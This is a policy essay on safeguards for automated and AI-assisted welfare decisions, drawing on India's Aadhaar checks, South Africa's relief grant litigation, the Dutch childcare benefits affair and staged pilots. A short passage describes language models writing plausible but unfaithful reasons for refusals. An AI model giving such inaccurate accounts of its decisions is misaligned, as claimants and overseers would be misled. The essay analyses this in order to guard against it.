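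Average availability is a poor guide to the harm an outage does, because the timing of failures also matters. Aadhaar's authentication service was down for more than 54 hours in 2023. A minister replied that this amounted to 99.15% uptime and that other means of identification were always available, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI defends Aadhaar authentication uptime as system passes 100B transactions*. In Delhi, Singh and Chhatre found that UIDAI usually responded within two seconds, but the state's own server kept dropping out at the busiest hours. In Haryana, more than half of the failures they recorded fell in one week of June 2018.

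A shop can keep a printed list of households entitled to food and upload the transactions later. The agency can repeat last month's cash payment and correct any difference the month after. The agency should rehearse both fallbacks by switching the system off for a day at a few offices. An office that relies on an AI model should switch off the model too, in case its supplier has an outage.

### An exception route that staff can use

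India's Aadhaar Act says that nobody should lose a benefit because they cannot complete a check, and that they must be offered another means of identification. In October 2026, the social justice ministry issued a notification that lets people keep receiving benefits by using other documents, the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported. Another Hindi newspaper, Patrika (2026), mentions voter and ration cards among these documents.

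A rule made in Delhi doesn't help if the dealer's machine won't release grain without a match. Village officers in Andhra Pradesh could approve a ration by hand, but Jharkhand's online ration shops had no such override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a compulsory fallback and a complaints body with the authority to overrule the system. The person at the counter needs that authority too, because a family that needs food that day can't wait for a complaint to be resolved.

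The fallback also has to work for the people who need it. India's usual fallback, a code sent by phone, failed 18% of the time in Delhi, compared with 0.5% for fingerprints. Totapally and colleagues found that only 39% of people had linked a correct phone number to Aadhaar. If that also held for people with worn fingerprints, a code could help at most 39 in 100 of them. Codes also don't work in a network outage. Paper records, a nominated relative or a neighbour who vouches for the person would still work.

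A second document reduces failures only if people can use it instead of the first. Suppose 2% of people cannot use Aadhaar and, independently, 2% have no valid voter card. An agency that accepts either document would shut out 0.04% of people, while one that requires both would shut out almost 4%. On 30 October 2026 an Indian minister proposed using voter cards to identify recipients, and a week later he said the cards would be "added" to Aadhaar. The government had reportedly issued no order by mid-November. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) notes that a revision of the electoral rolls had removed about 130 million names.

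Staff should be able to use the exception route without asking permission, up to a limit that the agency sets from local failure rates. A shop with 500 households and a 2% failure rate would need about ten exceptions in a normal month, so a limit of 25 would leave plenty of room. In the worst districts of Andhra Pradesh, however, more than 5% of cards failed, and a shop of that size would need about 26. When a shop goes over its limit, an inspector should call or visit, but the shop should keep serving people so that a broken scanner doesn't leave anyone without food.

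Each exception should leave a record of the household, the reason, the amount and the staff member who approved it. Auditors then check a random sample of exceptions by visiting the households. If they check 60 and every household confirms that it got its grain, probably fewer than 5% of all exceptions are invented.

### Whether exceptions bring back fraud

The main objection to exceptions is that a dishonest dealer could record false ones and sell the grain. There is good evidence that removing a check can bring fraud back. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a study of India's cooking-gas subsidy, which the government began paying through Aadhaar-linked bank transfers before unexpectedly dropping that method. Under the transfers, purchases by eligible households fell 11–14%. After the transfers ended, purchases recovered and black-market fuel prices fell 13–19%, which suggests that people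 were diverting subsidised gas again. The study could not rule out that some of the initial fall in purchases came from genuine households losing access.

In that case, though, the government removed the check for everybody, whereas an exception route removes it for a few people and records who they are. In Andhra Pradesh's jobs programme, leakage fell substantially after the state introduced biometric payments, even though officials could still use paper fingerprints or their own confirmation instead.

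A fingerprint check also stops less fraud than its supporters often assume. It can show that a real cardholder came to the shop, but a dealer can still hand over four kilograms and record five. The New Indian Express' *2.4K ‘dead’ workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026) reports that an audit found 2,487 cases in which dead construction workers had apparently received rations through Aadhaar. Relatives may have used their own fingerprints on a shared card, or some of the workers may have been alive, like the pensioners in Haryana. The check did not establish whether the ration was due in either case.

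If a wrongful denial is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, as in the earlier example, an exception route does more good than harm unless it lets through more than roughly nine false claims for every genuine one. An audit would catch abuse long before it reached that level.

### Queue the case and keep paying

People can lose benefits when an AI system flags a doubt about them and nobody resolves it. Odisha "temporarily suspended" rice for more than two million people who had not completed a new identity check on their ration cards. *Burden of proof* describes a woman whose worn fingers failed the same kind of check. When she returned for her wheat, the dealer told her that her card had been deleted. According to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*, the government cancelled 24.9 million cards between 2020 and 2025, for reasons including failed identity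 checks, and says it has received no complaints of wrongful deletion. A count of complaints would leave out people who don't know where to complain.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes that software that helps to allocate humanitarian aid may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population, which gives no evidence of how the rule works in practice. The rule is still sensible for benefits. Software could approve a clear claim or pass a doubtful one to an official, and only the official could refuse it.

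The rule can fail in two ways. First, people may go without money while they wait for a review. Existing recipients should therefore continue to be paid, and new applicants should get a provisional payment if the review takes longer than a fixed time. Second, the budget may run out before everyone in the queue is reached, in which case a low rank has the same effect as a refusal. Nowak cites a cash programme in Togo that used phone data to rank households and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. An agency that ranks people should therefore count everyone below the cut-off as denied when it measures errors.

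Some cases justify stopping a payment before the review is complete, for instance when 300 new claims name the same bank account. An official should make that decision, record the evidence and set a date by which payment resumes unless the agency has proved its case.

Continuing to pay costs money. In the example of a million claims, the agency would pay $3.8 million a month to the 19,000 ineligible people it had flagged. Stopping all flagged payments would instead withhold $1.96 million a month from 9,800 people who were entitled to it, and a slow review would cost the agency nothing. Paying until the review is finished gives the agency a reason to hire enough reviewers.

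## Notice, appeal and compensation

An official who keeps a payment going during a review still needs to hear from the recipient. Telangana cancelled ration cards without notice, so families could not point out a mistake until they had lost their rations.

### What a claimant needs, in order

A notice has to reach the claimant before the benefit stops, with enough time to reply. It may go to an address or online account the claimant no longer uses, so if nobody replies, staff should try a phone call or a visit before they stop the benefit.

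The notice should state the rule, the fact that put the claimant outside it, and the source of that fact. For example, "Your bank account received R700 on 3 June, and the limit for the month is R624" identifies the deposit the claimant has to explain, while "Income above the limit" does not. The notice should also list the evidence that would change the decision.

People then need a way to answer that doesn't require a phone or an internet connection, such as an office counter where staff write down what they say. Whoever reviews the answer must be free to look at evidence the agency has never seen and to change the result.

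Payment should continue during an appeal, which can take a long time. Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* describes a queue of well over 100,000 social security cases in the UK. At $200 a month, someone who lost after eight months would owe $1,600 if the agency treated the payments as a debt, so a cautious person might turn the money down. The agency could promise not to recover the money from anyone who appealed honestly.

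A claimant who wins an appeal should receive arrears from the day the benefit was first due, without having to apply again. The agency should also look for other people with the same fault in their files. Otherwise each of them has to win a separate appeal, as people did under Robodebt.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant, which initially paid R350 a month and now pays R370. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the grant's rules tightened.

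At first, people could apply electronically or by other available means. New regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications. They also cut the income limit from R595 a month to R350, though the government raised it to R624 that August after another lawsuit.

SASSA asks each applicant's bank how much money came in that month, and refuses anyone whose deposits exceed the limit. *A peek behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (May, 2026) reports that the banks provide this information under contract. SASSA also searches government databases, including those of the tax office, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. People were still listed in these databases long after they had left a job or a course, and SASSA refused them without finding out why. If the bank and the databases disagreed, SASSA went by the bank's figure.

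Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister to pay for their mother's medicine. The money is in her account for an hour, but it is above the R624 limit, so SASSA refuses her for that month. She can appeal within 90 days, but only online, and the regulations bar her from submitting anything she didn't provide when she applied. The application form has nowhere to upload a receipt or a letter from her sister, so the appeal tribunal would see the same R700 and refuse her too.

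Both sides in the court case accepted that between 10% and 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed this on early faults in its system and on applicants who hadn't supplied correct bank details or phone numbers.

Wits University says the number of people who benefited fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes this to the digital process. Both numbers appear in the judgment, but they count different things. More than 16 million is the number who benefited in the early stages, while 5.6 million is the number SASSA approved in April 2022. The fairest comparison is with the month before:

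| | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

SASSA approved the same share of applications in April as in March, so the sudden fall came almost entirely from people who didn't apply. A count of refusals or appeals would have missed them. The online-only rule and the lower income limit took effect at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. By March 2023, when the limit was R624, the number of applications had mostly recovered, but SASSA was turning down a larger share.

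### The 2025 ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued the government. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. The table lists the main orders alongside the government's arguments from the High Court and from its later appeal.

| Rule | High Court's order | Government's argument |
|---|---|---|
| People may apply only online | SASSA must also accept applications at its offices | Offices would be costly and slow, and people can borrow a phone |
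| Any money received counts against the limit | Only regular income counts, or regular support the person has a legal right to | The grant meets one month's need, so any money usable that month should count |
| SASSA checks bank deposits and databases | Both checks are invalid | The checks prevent fraud and are the most reliable way to handle millions of claims |
| Appeals may not include new evidence | Appeals may include it | The government conceded that the appeal was too narrow |
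| Payments stop if the budget runs out | Payments may not depend on this | The budget has never run out |

The judge also found the income limit and the size of the grant unconstitutional, because both had lost value to inflation. He ordered the government to plan how to raise them and to produce, within four months, a separate plan for paying approved people on time.

Judge Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud. But the government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify and budgeted for only 10.5 million, and he concluded that officials were using these safeguards as barriers to close the gap. He also called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases.

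The order goes further than this reasoning required. By striking out both checks, it would leave SASSA with only an applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The campaigners had offered the court a milder alternative for the bank check, under which SASSA would ignore the results until it had fixed the faults. A check of deposits could still be useful if SASSA then asked the applicant about the R700 and waited for an answer.

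The Department of Social Development's *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* said the government disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* describes the grounds for the appeal. The Treasury argued that a person who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next should miss the grant in the first month and get it in the second. That is a coherent reading of emergency relief, but it works badly when the money is a loan the person has to repay or belongs to someone else.

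The department also argued that applicants clearly had internet access, since many of the complaints in the case came from posts on X. But people without internet access can't post on X, so the complaints can't show how many applicants lack it. As for the cost of offices, SASSA already has offices where people can apply in person for other grants.

### The appeal hearing in August 2026

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices couldn't help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The government's lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach. Jason Brickhill, who represented the campaigners, said SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices.

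Brickhill told the court that errors in the databases "may be as high as 33%", meaning that a third of applicants were wrongly excluded. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), he added that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% of them fail. These are the campaigners' figures, but the High Court judgment mentions a similar error rate from a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team. Officials had told them that the employment data were one to two years old, so they used how often South Africans change jobs to estimate that the checks falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. This is a modelled estimate from before the bank check took priority, but it is still a serious warning, especially since the Treasury helped to write the report.

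Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the department, acknowledged that old data could wrongly exclude people. He said SASSA tells applicants why it refused them, and that they can then correct the database and appeal. The claimant must therefore persuade a different office, such as the unemployment fund, to change its record before the tribunal will see any difference. Correcting the database also doesn't help the woman with the R700, because her bank's record is accurate.

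The Treasury's main argument was that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp, while Roberts gives a top figure of R109 billion. The cost in March 2025 was R35.2 billion. The higher totals depend on how far the government would raise the grant and the income limit, so they are a poor argument against letting people show a receipt on appeal. Correcting errors would still be expensive. If 4.5 million people are wrongly refused R370 a month, paying them would cost about R20 billion a year.

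Brickhill replied that a government short of money should openly narrow who qualifies, rather than let faulty checks do it. Parliament and voters can argue about an income limit more easily than about a false match in an old database, and a false match cuts people off regardless of how poor they are.

The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

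The campaigners say in IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has used conditions on SASSA's budget to extend the same kind of checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. If they are right, the government is expanding the use of these checks while its second-highest appeal court decides whether they are lawful.

### Reading appeal statistics

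Brickhill called the 99% failure rate a "massive red flag", but an official could read it as proof that SASSA is nearly always right. Neither conclusion follows from the rate alone. Consider two invented agencies that each refuse 100,000 people:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 800 | 3,000 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 500 | 1,000 |
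| Appeals that succeed | 800 | 40 |
| Success rate | 62% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 200 | 29,960 |

Agency A makes few mistakes, and its tribunal considers new evidence and corrects every mistake brought before it. Agency B makes mistakes 30 times as often, but its appeals rerun the same data and repeat nearly all of them. Anyone who judged the agencies by how often appeals against them succeed would choose Agency B, because its appeals rarely correct a mistake.

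The British figures look more like Agency A's. In the last quarter of 2025, UK tribunals found for the claimant in 58% of the social security and child support appeals they decided at a hearing, or about 8,400 people, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly*. This doesn't show how accurate the original decisions were, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, and the tribunal may have seen evidence that the first official never had, such as a medical letter.

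Claimants do better when they can speak to the tribunal. In Northern Ireland, 58.2% of appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in 2025–26, which Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* says is higher than the rate for other appeals. This may be partly because people with stronger cases choose to attend. But a tribunal can also ask someone at a hearing what a deposit was for, which it can't do when it only has the file.

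Many people who have been wronged never appeal. Michigan's review reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. A low success rate can discourage people from appealing. John Mokoele, who directs grant appeals at South Africa's social development department, told The Citizen that most appellants now realise "even appealing may not yield positive results", and he credited better data checks for this. If people stop appealing because they expect to lose, the number of appeals will fall whether or not the decisions have improved.

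An agency can learn more from successful appeals by recording why each one succeeded. If 300 of Agency A's 800 successful appeals involve the same vehicle register, it should recheck every refusal that relied on that register. It still needs its random sample of re-decided claims to find errors in refusals that nobody appealed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The largest attempt so far to compensate families for this kind of mistake followed the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The Dutch government pays part of a family's childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored high. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data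 protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model put some families under suspicion, but fraud investigators also picked out childcare agencies they distrusted and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, including parents who had done nothing wrong.

The size of the demands ruined families. If parents had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove they had paid all of their own share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. The parents can prove they paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, but have lost the receipt for the other €500. The authority would demand the full €10,000, although they would have owed only €417 if the benefit had covered the same five-sixths of their documented costs.

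Parents who appealed usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The low success rate on appeal therefore reflected a mistake that the judges shared with the tax authority. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the scheme in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

### Compensating the families

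Nearly 70,000 parents have applied to the Dutch repair scheme, and the state has recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the state clears many of their debts. Staff then assess each case in full. Parents with greater losses, for instance because they lost a home or fell ill, can claim additional damages.

The government had finished nearly all of the full assessments by the end of 2025, according to the progress report in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The additional damages are holding up the rest. Parents can enter their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, which can produce an offer within a month. They can instead tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out the damages with them and takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's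 *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose SGH.

The finance ministry had hoped that more parents would use its website. Their choice to go elsewhere is understandable, since the ministry is responsible for the tax authority that wronged them. An agency planning a repair scheme should expect many victims to prefer a slower body they trust, and should give that body enough staff.

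SGH closes too few cases to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027. It closes about 300 a month and would need to close at least 675. That required rate, over the 15 months from October 2026, suggests that about 10,000 cases remain, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. In a September 2026 parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) put the wait before SGH begins a case at 180 days.

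Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge, has set up a task force to speed up the work. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that she still hopes to finish by the end of 2027, although thousands of formal objections are outstanding, and that the budget is approaching €12 billion. This is about €300,000 for each recognised parent, though the money also pays for staff, support and help for the children. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the target is likely to slip and that each year of delay costs around €200 million. Some parents are claiming penalty payments because the state has missed its legal deadlines.

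In October 2026 the government was still proposing changes to the rules. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that would spell out the steps for parents and municipalities, the time limits and the available support. The bill would also give parents who have moved abroad the same conditions as those in the Netherlands, though both changes would have been more useful at the start.

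Some of this delay is hard to avoid. An agency can calculate how much money it wrongly took from someone, but staff have to talk to the person to judge whether the debt caused a divorce or depression, so the two kinds of loss need different treatment. The agency can return the money with interest as soon as it knows whom it harmed, and offer a fixed sum to people who don't want to prove further losses. Staff then have more time to assess the most serious cases. Members of the Dutch parliament similarly asked Palmen in October to bring simple cases forward, and she said this was already happening.

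An agency can find the people affected by an error more easily if its records show how it reached each decision, as Australia's did for averaged debts. With an AI system, the agency must store the data, model version, settings and result for each decision. If it later discovers that a version misread part-time wages, it can rerun those decisions, list the people affected and send them the money they are owed. This requires keeping personal data for longer, so the agency should set a deletion date that leaves enough time for appeals and for hidden errors to surface.

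### Reasons from an AI system

The Global Center on AI Governance joined the South African case to advise the court on automated decisions. Its lawyer argued that anyone refused the means of survival is owed "individualised, intelligible reasons", and that an online rejection without an explanation does not meet that standard. A system of fixed rules can easily meet it, because the system can give the rule behind a refusal as the reason, and the claimant can check that rule against the law.

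A machine learning model may produce only a score. A letter could list what raised the score, such as a recent move or an unusual pattern of deposits, but moving house is not a legal ground for refusing a benefit. As with any flag, staff must base a refusal on what they then establish, and the letter should cite those findings. Where a model predicts a fact, as Kenya's does with household income, people should be able to replace the prediction with evidence of what they earn.

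Language models can write a convincing letter for almost any refusal. If an agency gives a model the claimant's file and the outcome and asks for the reasons, the model will probably find a plausible one in the file, whatever caused the refusal. Asking the model that made the decision is not much safer, since its account may leave out something that influenced the decision. A claimant could spend a month disproving the stated reason and then be refused again for a different one.

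Agencies can reduce this risk by using the model only to read documents and leaving the calculation to a fixed rule, as in the earlier payslip example. The software then fills in the letter from the record of that calculation. The model may translate or simplify the letter, and staff can compare its version with the record.

If a model directly influences the result, staff can test its explanations by changing the facts they cite. Suppose 500 draft refusal letters each give a single deposit as the reason. Staff remove that deposit from copies of the files and run the system again. If it still refuses 120 of the claims, the letters for those claims were wrong or incomplete. Some of the 120 may have had a second valid reason for refusal, which the letter should have mentioned so that the claimant could answer both at once.

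AI could also make proper appeals affordable. Van Eeden warned that replacing South Africa's automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". His warning has some basis, because if a million appeals a month took 20 minutes each, SASSA would need about 2,800 people working on them for 120 hours a month each. Better first decisions would prevent many of those appeals. For the rest, a current AI model could read an applicant's bank statement and a letter from their sister, and approve the clear cases the same day. A person would decide any case the model couldn't approve.

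An appeal has to consider evidence that the first decision lacked, such as a new document or the claimant's own account. Sending the same file back to the same model would repeat the problem with the South African appeal. Changing the prompt may not be enough, because different setups of one model can make the same mistakes.

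## Piloting and widening in stages

An agency can limit how many people a mistake affects by introducing its system in a few places and widening it only if the results there are good enough. The Indian states of Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint checks place by place in a random order, which let economists compare places that had the checks with similar places still waiting for them. The checks left benefit recipients better off in Andhra Pradesh but worse off in Jharkhand.

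### The Jharkhand experiment

Until 2016, households in Jharkhand collected their grain by showing a ration card, and dealers recorded the sales on paper. The state then began to install machines that checked fingerprints against Aadhaar and kept digital records. It randomised the order of installation across 132 sub-districts in ten districts. The checks began in 87 of these about nine months before they reached the other 45 in May 2017.

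Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries and compared the grain they received with the grain the state sent to the shops. They needed the state's records to measure any savings in grain and the survey to find out who had lost grain.

On average, the checks did not reduce leakage, but they raised the cost of collecting grain by 17%, largely because people made more wasted trips to the shop. Households whose ration cards still had no linked Aadhaar number after six months lost 62% of the value of their grain.

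An average can hide a loss like this. If 5% of households lost 62% of their grain and the rest lost nothing, the average ration would fall by only 3%, which a survey might not detect.

The checks failed to reduce leakage partly because the state still sent every shop its full amount of grain, so dealers could keep whatever nobody collected. The checks also targeted a small problem. The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi pointed out on the website Ideas for India that at most 3% of the state's ration cards were fake before the reform. Leakage had already fallen from over 80% to about 20% in a decade, and most of what remained came from dealers who gave people short rations or recorded sales that never took place.

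The state was cancelling ration cards during the same period and calling them fake. The Wire reports that 213 of the 3,901 cards the researchers sampled had been cancelled, and that only 26 of those were fake. The other 88% belonged to real households. Some of these households may have been ineligible, but Drèze and his co-authors think they were few, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

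Jharkhand extended the fingerprint checks to the comparison areas without waiting for the results, which the researchers first published in 2020. The pilot was well designed, but the state had no stage gate, which is a condition set in advance that a rollout must meet before it reaches more people.

### Grain that existed only on paper

In July 2017 Jharkhand introduced a second reform, called reconciliation. The state reduced each dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain the dealer should still have in stock according to the new digital records. A dealer who received 7,500 kilograms a month and recorded sales of 6,800 would get 700 kilograms less the following month.

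This could have stopped dealers from selling uncollected grain on the side, but the state counted stock from all the months since each machine was installed. At 700 kilograms a month, the dealer in the example would have built up 7,700 kilograms in 11 months, more than a full delivery. The average dealer in the 87 early sub-districts had about that much on record by the end of June. Many had already disposed of some or all of it, so they had too little grain to hand out when the state cut their deliveries.

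Government spending on grain fell. In the first month, 22% to 34% of the drop, depending on the area, came out of people's rations, and the rest came from reduced leakage. Over four months, the share that came out of rations rose to 49%. In the early areas alone, an additional 1.6 million people received no grain in the first month. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the series of reforms.

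Dealers and cardholders both complained. The state granted more and more exemptions and paused the reform after four months. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended.

### The dispute over the fall in leakage

Muralidharan and his co-authors summarised their findings for the public as a trade-off in which corruption fell but exclusion rose. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi objected that this gave the false impression that the trade-off was backed by experimental evidence. The state had randomised the fingerprint checks, which did not reduce leakage, but it had introduced reconciliation everywhere at once. The critics also noted that an opinion article by the researchers said leakage had fallen but did not mention that the reform collapsed within four months.

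*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the researchers' reply in Ideas for India, accepted that they should have drawn the distinction. It maintained that reconciliation reduced leakage, because spending and leakage both fell abruptly in July 2017, while sugar, salt and kerosene, which the reform did not cover, showed no such change. The fall was also larger where the fingerprint checks had started earlier, as one would expect if larger recorded stocks led to larger cuts. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests they expected to steal less.

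In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) replied that this missed their main concern. They doubted that the study had shown, by experiment or otherwise, any sustained fall in leakage.

The researchers make the stronger case about July 2017, since nobody has offered another explanation for such a sudden drop in only the commodities the reform covered. But Drèze and his co-authors are right that the drop is weak evidence for a lasting gain. Much of it came from making dealers give up grain left over from earlier months, which the state could do only once. Drèze and his co-authors read the study's figures as showing that, by the fourth month, leakage was above its earlier trend and people were still getting less grain.

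The researchers argue that the transition caused most of the damage. Using random differences in dealers' recorded stocks, they estimate that starting every dealer at zero would have reduced leakage by less, but without significant harm to beneficiaries on average. The estimate is plausible, though the state did not try this approach during the study. It also would not have helped everyone. Before reconciliation, a dealer might give rice to a widow whose fingerprints failed, since the shop would receive a full delivery next month anyway. Under reconciliation, the dealer would have to bear the cost of that rice, however carefully the state had managed the change.

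Jharkhand could have settled much of this dispute by introducing reconciliation in a random order too. This would have provided a comparison group for the reform that did the most harm, and far fewer people would have faced shortages in the first month.

### Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards

A few years earlier, Andhra Pradesh had changed how it paid pensions and wages on the rural jobs programme. Recipients had collected their money at the post office. The state gave them biometric Smartcards and appointed an agent in each village to check fingerprints and pay out the cash. It randomised the order of the rollout across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people in total.

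VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017), by the same three researchers, reports that leakage fell by about 40%. The state spent the same amount as before, so recipients got the difference. They also waited less for their payments. The researchers found no loss of access to either programme, and at least 90% of recipients in Smartcard areas preferred the new system.

The researchers attribute the contrast mainly to the governments' different goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, phased in the change and let officials override a failed check. Jharkhand aimed to save money and offered no override that worked in practice. Internet quality seems to have mattered less, since the checks did no more harm in parts of Jharkhand with poor coverage than in parts with good coverage.

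This comparison is informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overrides or of a gradual rollout, because the two states differed in many other ways. A village agent who hands over cash also has different opportunities to cheat from a dealer who weighs out rice. VoxDev also notes that Andhra Pradesh had an unusually capable administration. A successful pilot in a country's best-run offices may be a poor guide to how a system will work elsewhere, so an agency should include some of its worst-run offices in the pilot.

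### Four stages for an AI system

An AI system that helps decide benefits can go through four stages, with a check between stages. It first runs alongside the existing process without affecting decisions, then advises staff, then decides for a small group, and finally decides for more people.

In the silent stage, the software processes real claims, but officials decide them as before, without seeing its answers. Independent staff then re-decide the cases where the software and the officials disagreed, along with a random sample of those where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. This stage exposes mismatched records, missing data and unexpected numbers of flags without affecting claimants.

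Jharkhand could have run both its reforms this way. Dealers could have scanned people's fingerprints and given them their grain whatever the result, which would have shown who would fail the scan. Inspectors could have weighed the stock in a hundred shops before the state reduced any deliveries. They would probably have found that much of the grain on record was gone.

The second stage tests how staff react to the software, which silent running cannot show. Officials see its advice on a randomly chosen half of their cases, and the agency compares their decisions on those cases with their decisions on the other half, as in the child-protection trials described earlier. If officials make more mistakes with the advice than without it, the agency should change the software or the way it presents its advice.

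The system's results first reach claimants as decisions in the third stage, and then only for a small group. The agency compares this group with similar claimants under the old process. The agency can randomise individual claims if the two groups won't affect each other, but it should randomise offices if the new system changes how a whole office works.

The comparison may need more people than officials expect. If the old process wrongly denies 2% of eligible people, the agency would need to check about 3,800 eligible people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Randomising whole offices would require more, because claims handled in the same office tend to go wrong together. The agency should also compare how many people apply in each group, since the new process may put some off, as South Africa's online-only rule may have done.

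People who depend on a benefit can't refuse to take part in a live test. The agency should tell them about it, give them an exception route, and promise that nobody will receive less money or food than they would have under the old process. To keep that promise, the agency has to run both processes for a while, which it can afford only while the group is small.

In the fourth stage, the agency extends the system to more offices. It can randomise the order in which they join, so that those still waiting provide a comparison. It should also make one change at a time and apply the system only to new decisions at first. Jharkhand's backdated stock counts show the danger of applying a new system to past records. An agency that ran a new fraud model over six years of old files would send out accusations covering all six years in the first month, before it had learned how many were wrong.

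An agency also has to be ready to act on what the software produces. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes classifying a public system as not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for broader deployment. The classification depends on whether the institution has the staff, data, budget, legal basis and working procedures for that stage. Some gaps should stop a deployment, while others might only limit it to a pilot.

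They base this on two AI projects in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected its first data and began building a model within two months, but negotiating access to more schools took over six more months. The tool has reached about a dozen schools, and expanding it further depends partly on whether there are services to which schools can refer the children. Two projects are too few to validate the framework, which sets no numerical thresholds. Still, the need for enough services to handle referrals applies directly to benefits, because a model that flags 5,000 claims a month is not ready for an office that can review 500.

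### How much 300 clean checks prove

The decision to widen a pilot should depend on a numerical error threshold, and the sample size limits how low an error rate the agency can establish. Suppose independent staff re-decide 300 randomly chosen denials from a pilot with full evidence and find no mistakes. If 1% of all the denials were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its denials are wrong. When a check finds no mistakes, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

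If 1% of denials are wrongful, a pilot with 2,000 denials harms 20 people, whom the agency could probably find and repay, while a national programme with a million denials harms 10,000. A result that is good enough for one stage may therefore be far too weak for the next. The table shows how many denials an agency would need to check, without finding a wrongful one, to be 95% confident of fewer than 100 wrongful denials.

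| Denials in the next stage | Wrongful denials if 1% are wrong | Clean checks needed for fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Any benefits system will probably make at least one mistake in 30,000 denials. An agency that cannot accept thousands of wrongful denials should not let software make a million denials on its own, regardless of the pilot's results.

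Requiring a perfect sample also has a drawback, because it rejects many good systems. If only 0.2% of a system's denials are wrong, a sample of 300 will still contain at least one mistake 45% of the time. The agency can be fairer to such systems by checking more cases and allowing a mistake or two:

| Denials checked | Mistakes allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.2% are wrong |
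|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 475 | 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

All three versions are equally strict with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, but the agency has to choose one before it sees any results.

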